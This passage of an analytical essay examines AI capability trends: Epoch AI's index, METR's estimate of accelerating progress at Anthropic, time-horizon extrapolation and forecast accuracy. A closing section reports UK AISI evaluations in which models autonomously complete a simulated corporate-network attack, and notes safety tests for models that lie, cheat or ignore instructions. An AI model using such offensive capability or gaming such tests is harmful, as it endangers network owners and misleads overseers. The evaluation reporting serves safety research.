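A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured how far the curve missed later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It mainly compared errors over the next six months. In the September 2026 edition of the ECI, for example, a line through the six reasoning records up to GPT-5 misses the four records of the following six months by 1.4 points (root mean square), while a line through all 11 records since GPT-4 misses them by 1.8. A single step like this proves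 little, so the method repeats it along the whole series.

Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models showed a jump in level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On any single measure, however, several accelerating curves did almost as well. Epoch AI concluded that progress had accelerated but that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

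Only WeirdML V2 was best described by a single straight line. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change in trend. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so the speed-up may not apply to AI capabilities in general.

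By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that ECI scores were rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. The second figure depends heavily on GPT-4. A line through the ten record-setting non-reasoning models in Epoch's table rises by 6.4 points a year, or 10.8 without GPT-4. Excluding GPT-4 also reduces the ratio between the reasoning and non-reasoning slopes from 2.2 to 1.3.

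The evidence that the frontier as a whole changed pace, rather than only jumped, also depends on GPT-4. If the series starts with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, a constant slope of 14.1 points a year with a jump of 3.7 points in September 2024 fits about as well as two different slopes. But that leaves only four records before the jump, spread over less than four months, which is too few to rule out a large change in slope. GPT-4's long lead is evidence that progress was slow in 2023, but a slope that depends on a single model far ahead of its rivals is unreliable. The ECI data support some kind of break in 2024 more strongly than they support any particular ratio between the slopes before and after it.

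Fithian found that difficulty barely rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, so small gains in ability lengthen time horizons a lot in that range. The leading models passed through it between GPT-4 and the end of 2024. Other things being equal, horizon growth should then have slowed, but Epoch AI found that it sped up, which strengthens the case for a break in the trend.

### The Mythos Preview jump

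The next possible break appeared in the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, which also uses internal benchmarks. Anthropic fitted a line to the eight models on its own frontier up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1.0 point above it, within the trend's error bars.

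A miss of 5.8 points is hard to attribute to ordinary scatter. With a line fitted to eight evenly spaced models, Mythos Preview would fall outside the 95% prediction interval unless the earlier models' scores were typically about 1.9 points or more from the line. But a single high score could have several explanations.

Some commentators took Opus 4.7 as evidence against an acceleration. They argued that if Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's research much faster, the next model should also have been above the trend line. Anthropic replied in effect that Opus 4.7 could not change the frontier's slope because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. That is correct for measuring the best available capability, but it does not answer the commentators' argument about the speed of research. Their argument is weak because a model takes months to develop, so one that came out soon after Mythos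 Preview could hardly have benefited much from it.

A sudden change of slope is also an awkward explanation. Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks before Opus 4.7, with Mythos Preview between them. If Opus 4.6 was on the old trend line and the new pace began there, the slope must have risen above 40 points a year, over three times the old pace. A jump, or a speed-up that began earlier, would not require so steep a slope. The essay *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* grants that the public models alone could suggest a step at Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace otherwise, but argues that the unreleased models that followed rule this reading out.

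### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR examined those models between August 12 and October 29, 2026, at Anthropic's invitation. Its data included three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also interviewed about 15 employees. On November 5, it estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Applied to a trend of 13.6 points a year, that would mean about 26 points a year, with a range of 20 to 38.

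A single jump the size of Mythos Preview's cannot account for this ratio. Over one year, the old slope plus a jump of 5.8 points gives a gain of 19.4 points, 1.4 times the old rate. The unreleased models must therefore have moved further from the old line, as they would if the slope had changed. But a year of data is too short to distinguish a steady new pace from several successive jumps.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The lowest estimate would mean hardly any acceleration. Overall, METR judged the pace to be about twice the historical one, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

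The way models are dated could affect the result. Suppose an analyst dates older models by their release, two months after training, and the newest ones by the end of training. A year of progress then appears to take ten months, and a recent rate of progress that is really 1.6 times the earlier rate appears to be 1.9 times it.

Lorica reports that the ratio also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Part of the difference may come from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. On the public ECI, Anthropic's best model was 3.1 points behind the frontier at the end of September 2025, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the lead. Its best score rose by 15.6 points in that time, while the frontier rose by 12.5, so about a fifth of Anthropic's gain went to closing the gap. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so the wider comparison presumably lacked other companies'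 unreleased models. Leaving those models out would make the other companies' recent progress look slower than it was.

The frontier, meaning the best score across all companies, can start rising faster even if no company speeds up. If one company gains 12 points a year and a rival that starts further back gains 18, the frontier rises by 12 a year until the rival overtakes, and by 18 afterwards. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate climbs as Anthropic's share increases. This effect cannot explain an acceleration in Anthropic's own revenue.

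Outsiders can test only the released models. Anthropic set 12 company records on the public ECI from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5. If the trend line through these records is allowed to change slope on October 1, 2025, the slope rises from 13.2 to 18.5 points a year, again a ratio of 1.4. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.5 to 11.1 points a year, which includes zero, so the public data are compatible both with METR's finding and with no acceleration. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in the essay on AI R&D, also says the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included.

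For those models, readers have to rely on METR. It wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain about them. So even a reader who trusts METR's honesty cannot judge how another careful analyst would have weighed the same evidence.

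### Objections to the estimate

METR acknowledges that the index covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, so its conclusion is limited to such tasks. Other evidence suggests that this limit matters. Epoch AI's study found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, and Naam points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts predict. Neither result tests Anthropic's models directly, and slow growth at OpenAI does not rule out an increase in its pace. Still, the finding that progress is twice as fast applies only to gradable tasks.

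The old pace may also have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists this among METR's caveats, referring to growth between 2023 and 2025. If Anthropic's normal pace were 17 points a year instead of 13.6, a recent pace of 26 would be a speed-up of only 1.5 times, rather than 1.9. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that earlier progress may also have been understated. On the ECI, whose scale differs slightly from the AECI's, the industry's frontier rose by about 12.5 points in the year before October 2025 and more slowly before 2024, which is some evidence that 13.6 was not unusually slow.

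Somebody may have picked October 2025 as the date of the break because the scores turn upwards there. If so, the ordinary interval is too narrow. On a logarithmic scale, METR's ratio is about four standard errors above 1. Andrews's threshold of 8.85 for a squared statistic corresponds to about three, so the estimate would survive a search of the kind he considered, though his threshold is only a rough guide for so short a series. The scores of Models 2, 3 and 4 are better evidence that the acceleration is not just a result of picking the date, because those models finished training after the argument over Mythos Preview had begun in the spring. Their scores were therefore new evidence on an existing question, and they supported acceleration. They do not settle the choice of benchmarks, which could still bring the ratio down to 1.1.

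METR thought that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that the models of that summer had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but that is a separate question from the rate of progress.

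### Evidence about the cause

The speed-up of 2024 coincided with reasoning models, but Epoch AI notes that several things changed within the same few months. Models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and developers used much more reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct results) and spent more computing power on each answer. Because these changes happened together, a plot of scores by date cannot show which of them made the trend steeper.

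METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic. Compute would have to grow faster to explain the new slope, because steady growth would only sustain the old one. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions add up, AI assistance supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the ratio of the new pace to the old, so without other causes the pace would be 1.7 times the old one. METR believes that other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the causes of the speed-up may have changed while the trend line kept rising. Anthropic, for instance, attributed the Mythos Preview jump to human research, without giving details.

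Employees' estimates of their own productivity are the weakest evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

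Counts of code are harder to exaggerate but also hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This assumes that a line of code is still worth what it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. A simple model shows why the estimate is so far below eight. If research output depends equally on coding and on everything else, growing with the square root of each, eight times the code yields 2.8 times the output. If coding counts for only a third, output doubles. A company's progress may speed up by less than either figure, since it also depends on how many experiments the available chips can run.

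METR got a more direct account from interviews, in which Anthropic staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and seldom through fully autonomous contributions. Anthropic was least willing to publish the most informative evidence on causes. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them by saying that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

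## Extending a trend into the future

In their 2025 paper on time horizons, Kwa and colleagues used their trend line to predict that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of one hour. At one doubling every 207 days, reaching it would take a little over four years. The prediction assumes that the line describes past results well, that the causes of past growth will persist, and that the measure will mean the same thing for much longer tasks.

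### Testing the premises

How well the trend line fits the data is the easiest premise to check. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that METR's regression has an R² of 0.98, meaning that the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. On a different set of tasks, *WeirdML Time Horizons* also finds that a single curve fits its models from June 2023 to February 2026 remarkably well, although a language model estimated how long the tasks take humans.

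A high R² shows that horizons rose a great deal with little scatter, but it is weak evidence about the shape of the curve. A straight line fitted to points taken exactly from the accelerating curve in the table below would have an R² of 0.997.

The causes of a trend are harder to judge. Models improve because developers spend more on them and find better methods, and either source of improvement can run out. Ge and colleagues argue that larger models and more data drove progress before 2023, and that training models to reason has driven it since. If they are right, anyone who extends the trend is assuming that there will be another breakthrough.

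Growth also slows when a new method has no room left to expand. Suppose a company spends 5% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, and increases that amount tenfold a year while its total compute grows fourfold. Reinforcement learning would take up the entire budget in a little over three years, so its growth has to slow by then. An analysis of METR's January 2026 horizons predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

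METR's investigation of Anthropic, by contrast, suggests that the company's speed-up may continue. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted. If AI assistance now causes most of it, as METR estimates, better models would strengthen the assistance that drives further growth. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

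The last premise weakens as the forecast gets longer. Fithian found that doubling the human time does not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount, so the trend line could bend even if ability rises steadily. A horizon of months also refers to projects that usually involve other people, and METR's earlier suites did not test such projects.

### Curves that share a past

Even if all the past data are accurate, several curves can fit them. The horizons below are made up. The exponential doubles every four months. The accelerating curve's doubling time has shrunk from five months to 3.3 months over the last two years. The S-shaped curve levels off at 80 hours.

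| Date | Exponential | Accelerating | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| One year ago | 60 minutes | 49 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Today | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| In one year | 64 hours | 119 hours | 38 hours |
| In two years | 512 hours | 2,700 hours | 70 hours |

The past values differ by at most about a third, which is well within the usual uncertainty of a time horizon, but the highest forecast for two years from now is almost 40 times the lowest.

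A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's TH1.1 results found the same problem in real data. It covered models up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and compared an exponential trend with two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four scored almost the same at predicting results left out of the fit, and the average squared error of their predicted success rates was nearly identical, at 0.067. Yet the levelling curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three always reached it eventually. Forecasters therefore have to choose between them based on what they believed beforehand.

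A METR researcher replied that METR's data go back to 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier trend badly. Including the older models in the reanalysis brought the predictive scores even closer together, but it also revealed a bend that none of the smooth curves fit well. Later results have not settled the question either, because METR's estimates of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview are both far below a month.

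### A predicted plateau

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and found that the curve's midpoint had already passed, on June 6, 2025. Kwa and colleagues had placed the midpoint far in the future. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, whereas METR had fitted its line to logarithms. Suppose a curve predicts half a minute for GPT-4, which had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the old suite. The prediction is too low by a factor of 11, but its squared error is only 24. A prediction for GPT-5 that is 10% below its 138 minutes has a squared error of 190. The S-curve can therefore miss the early models badly and still have a low total error if it fits the latest ones closely. Ge and colleagues acknowledge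 that the two curves are not directly comparable and that they tested the fit only on the data used to make it.

New results provide a better test. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint. METR measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 that August, so a midpoint in June implies a ceiling between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite. Its wide confidence interval still allowed for a plateau, but the interval for Opus 4.6 three months later started at 5 hours, so models had passed the predicted ceiling by the month the paper appeared.

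The paper also proposes a second curve, which separates a model's basic ability from its reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve, weighted by γ₁ and γ₂. The reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. The fitted midpoint is November 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning ability.

Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several staggered S-curves can look roughly exponential until the midpoint of the last curve, after which it levels off. However, the growth rate of such a product can only fall as the curves level off, whereas METR's time horizons grew faster after 2024. The fitted version can reproduce that speed-up because its reasoning term starts with the first reasoning models. But it has no term for whatever method comes next, so its eventual plateau is an assumption.

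METR's old suite had too few hard tasks to show whether growth began to slow in June 2026. The results on its new suite that November give little support to the predicted plateau, since METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities. Even if both predictions failed, that would not prove that growth will stay exponential. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible, and say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one.

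### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

The equation for an S-curve explains why a forecaster can always move the plateau further away. It is

horizon = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k the early growth rate and t₀ the date of the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is almost the same as

L × e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt).

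Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve with ceiling L, growth rate k and midpoint t₀ is nearly an ordinary exponential. Early data can determine k and the product L × e^(−kt₀), but not L and t₀ separately. If the horizon initially doubles every four months, a curve with a ceiling of 160 hours has almost the same early values as one with a ceiling of 80 hours and a midpoint four months earlier.

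The curve falls below its early exponential by a fraction equal to horizon / L, where L is the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the horizon is only 10% lower than exponential growth would have made it, and at the midpoint it is half what exponential growth would have made it. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval on the old suite was more than four times the estimate, so a single result near the midpoint could not reveal the bend. Estimating the ceiling usually takes several results from after the midpoint, when the slowdown is already under way.

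### How errors grow with time

A forecast can go wrong even if growth keeps the same average rate. In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of the horizon rises each quarter by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the effects of the shocks last. If a forecaster estimates the average rise from the last m quarters and extends it τ quarters ahead, the expected squared error is

σ²(τ + τ²/m),

where σ² is the variance of one quarter's shock. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested forecasts of this kind on 53 technologies in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016).

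The σ²τ part comes from future shocks, whose variances add up. The σ²τ²/m part comes from the estimated growth rate. An average over m quarters has a variance of σ²/m, and the forecaster repeats its error in each of the τ future quarters, which multiplies the variance by τ². For example, suppose a shock typically moves the horizon by half a doubling and the forecaster has two years of data (σ = 0.5, m = 8):

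| Quarters ahead | Variance from future shocks | Variance from the growth rate | 95% range, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 | factor of 2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | factor of 5 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | factor of 15 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 8.0 | factor of 110 |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. With seven years of data, the factor for a two-year forecast would fall from 15 to about 9, but only if the average growth rate had stayed the same throughout. The older METR data do not meet that condition.

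Ordinary regression gives narrower ranges because it assumes that results scatter around a fixed line, so a model well above the line does not change where the next one is expected to fall. The random walk instead assumes that every shock carries over to later results. Errors in measuring one model's horizon do not carry over to the next, so an analyst who counts them as shocks will make the range too wide.

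### Two years from Opus 4.6

The choice of doubling time makes an even larger difference. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. These are the extrapolations from that point at three of METR's published rates:

| Doubling time | Horizon in February 2028 | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 3,500 hours | January 2027 |
| 131 days | about 570 hours | June 2027 |
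| 207 days | about 140 hours | April 2028 |

At 40 hours a week, 3,500 hours is more than a year and a half of work, while 140 hours is three and a half weeks. The starting value is uncertain too. The slowest growth gives about 58 hours in 2028 if it starts from the bottom of Opus 4.6's 95% interval (5 hours), and the fastest growth gives over 19,000 hours if it starts from the top (66 hours).

Forecasts of a date look more precise than forecasts of a value. The three horizons for 2028 differ by a factor of 25, but the dates for reaching a one-month horizon are only 15 months apart, because fast growth soon closes a large gap. If the starting value is off by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time.

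With a doubling time of 131 days, a forecast made in February 2026 would give 83 hours for February 2027. The random walk above and the uncertainty about the starting value together give a 90% range of 14 to 485 hours. The low end would mean almost no growth in a year, and the high end would be almost three months of full-time work.

### How past forecasts turned out

Comparing old forecasts with later results tests more than how well a curve fits past data. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon in February 2025, a 207-day doubling time implies a horizon of about 3.2 hours 11 months later, when Opus 4.6 came out. METR measured about 12 hours. Even after Barry's correction for errors in task lengths, the estimate was 7.6 hours, more than twice the forecast. The long-run trend was too slow because it included older data. The 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated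 from 2024 models gives 5.4 hours, which is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that he had seen fairly strong arguments for very rapid progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5 had just scored 2 hours 17 minutes. For 2026, he expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2.

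METR staff have also guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR staff member, withdraws a forecast that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. In February, agents had already done some well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a compiler, though the results were imperfect.

A poll of METR staff around the end of 2025 shows how a forecast can become hard to score. On average, respondents gave a 68% chance that the horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. METR later reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview. Whether that counts as exceeding 16 hours is debatable, and the suite could not reliably measure a horizon of 32 hours.

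People with a good forecasting record have sometimes been much too cautious about AI. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, these "superforecasters" gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved that result in July 2025.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on which measure is checked. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion thread, compared the scenario with results that August. The scenario expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the month, and the best score was about 75%. Its accelerating curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and GPT-5's was 25 minutes.

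Both misses were less damaging than they looked. OpenAI's later audit implied that faulty tasks limit a legitimate score on SWE-bench Verified to about 84%, so the target may have been impossible to reach. Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026, a few months later than predicted. The AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

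In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group put the acceleration caused by AI five months ahead of the scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how much the report changed the group's forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this only about a 4% chance. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

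### From benchmark tasks to real work

An accurate forecast of a benchmark score may not tell employers what AI will do for them. Kwa and colleagues listed several differences between their tasks and ordinary work, and Transformer reproduces their list. Software can grade every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Lee adds that at work it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

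In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that company data show how much these differences matter. He puts the gap between predicted 80% horizons and those on real assignments at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, even after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible assignments. He also says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

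Part of the gap arises because an expert may be up to ten times faster than the newcomers whose times METR uses. If experts were ten times faster, the 33-fold gap at OpenAI would shrink to about threefold, and Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon would be 1.5 times OpenAI's figure instead of 15 times. But ten is the upper end of the estimates, and Mythos Preview was no longer the most capable model by the time OpenAI collected its latest data.

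Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If horizons at work doubled every four months, as they do on the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months. But at 80% success, OpenAI's figures from March to October imply a doubling time of roughly 19 months. At that pace, the horizon would take eight years to grow 33-fold, and the gap to the benchmark would double every five months. At 50% success, OpenAI's data imply a doubling time of about five months, close to the benchmark's, so Naam's case for a slower future is much stronger at 80% than at 50%.

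The mix of tasks could distort both figures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial...* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers' choices about what to delegate may explain part of the improvement. In one OpenAI breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. With equal numbers of the two, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the jobs, the rate would rise to 66% without any change in the agents. The mix can also understate improvement, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

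Agents have trouble with everyday errands as well as long tasks. ShellBench tests them on errands that involve emails, calendars and receipts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*, which relays a TechCrunch report, leading agents failed more than a third of all attempts. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs of a task less than half the time. In one task, agents missed that a child had to be collected from school in 79.5% of attempts.

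In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the METR chart mainly because a test that requires only 50% success does not show whether a model can work dependably. On the same curve, with a slope of β = 0.8, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an estimated 95% horizon of only about 24 minutes. METR's 80% horizons have grown about as fast as its 50% horizons, so shorter horizons at higher success rates do not by themselves mean slower progress. But Marcus is right that nobody has reliable data at 95% or 99%.

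### Research and judgment

METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment, where success is hard to define or check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply to these tasks.

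In the same report, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A model can apparently pass that bar without producing an evaluation that METR would use. Two verbal ratings cannot give a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

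Another METR test measures research progress in dollars. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and METR estimated that they spend about $2,500 worth of effort per 1% gain in speed. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on the current record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, of about 1% and 1.5% respectively. METR defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a model and a person would make equal progress, and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. People did better than the models with larger budgets. The test measures useful progress directly, but it covers only one project, and METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

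OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. Infobae reports that those who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra said all the central ideas came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long, but others complained that agents lack research taste.

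Benchmark gains may still be useful despite these results. In September, OpenAI said that its agents were speeding up research, but warned that overall progress probably would not keep up with its usage and coding figures because research has many other bottlenecks. A forecaster who expects benchmark gains to carry over fully has to explain how those bottlenecks will disappear. Agents' success on real assignments has risen, however, so a forecaster who expects no effect has to account for that increase.

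### Rules for a defensible forecast

A forecast based on a trend is worth taking seriously if the forecaster does the following:

- Name the exact quantity, including the version of the test, the success rate, the harness and whether unreleased models count. "AI will do month-long tasks by 2027" could refer to a 50% horizon on software puzzles or to dependable work in an office.
- Say who will decide the outcome and on what date. The forecast should also cover what happens if the test saturates and yields only a lower bound.
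- Give a range, and include the uncertainty about the latest result, the growth rate and future shocks. Without special reasons, the forecast should not extend much further ahead than the period of steady growth behind it.
- Show the result for at least one accelerating curve and one that levels off, and give each curve a probability. The best-fitting curve should not receive all the weight when the others fit almost as well.
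- Name the causes that have to continue, such as growth in spending or AI's contribution to research, and the evidence that would show they are weakening. Treat a deliberate pause as a separate case with its own probability.
- Apply the method to older data, using only the results available at the time, and report how far its forecasts missed in each direction.
- Forecast the effect on real work separately. The forecaster needs evidence from actual assignments for that step, and should say whether the gap to the benchmark is constant or growing.
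- Keep the original forecast public after revising it, and score it when the date arrives.

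## Records and trends in safety evaluations

Safety evaluations also produce records and trends, but a higher score is not always better. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, and a record on these is a warning. Others measure how often a model lies, cheats or ignores instructions, so a lower rate is better. Safeguard tests measure how well a model resists attempts to get around its restrictions, and their scores apply only to the attacks the testers tried.

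### Cyber tasks at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for tasks that involve finding and exploiting security flaws. It uses the 80% horizon and measures task length by how long a cyber expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raises the yearly growth factor from 2.8 to 5.9. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so it did not depend on one outstanding result.

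Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI thought it unclear whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI removed a token limit.

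Without failures on long tasks, AISI cannot tell how quickly success would decline on even longer ones. Six tasks are also a small sample, and repeating them does not make it larger. A model able to solve only 61% of tasks this long would still have a 5% chance of solving all six. Two companies' models beat the trend, so a lucky run by one model is an unlikely explanation. But both models took the same six tasks, and if those happen to be easy for AI, both estimated time horizons are too long.

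Measuring a trend can conflict with measuring a danger. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. It acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, but without it, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. Attackers choose their own budgets and software, so judging danger requires the best result that testers can get with any setup.

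Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a good argument against calling Mythos Preview unique but a poor argument against the danger, because a second model with the same skills does not make the first less capable.

### The first completed attack

AISI also has a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

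The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence that the later version was better. Together the two versions had nine completions in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the probability that exactly k of the nine would belong to the earlier version is

C(9, k) × C(11, 10 − k) / C(20, 10),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding the results for k = 0 to 3 gives 18.5%. Splits at least as uneven in the other direction are equally likely, so the total is 37%. This calculation is called Fisher's exact test. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%.

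By the same test, even 3 completions do not differ significantly from Opus 4.6's zero (p = 0.21). But a single genuine success shows that a model can carry out the whole attack, even if it fails every later attempt.

The exact success rate also matters less if an attacker can keep trying. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% interval runs from 7% to 65%. At a 7% success rate, ten attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and at 30% they give a 97% chance. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't hinder later ones, which is true in AISI's simulation because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, one failure might end the attack. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

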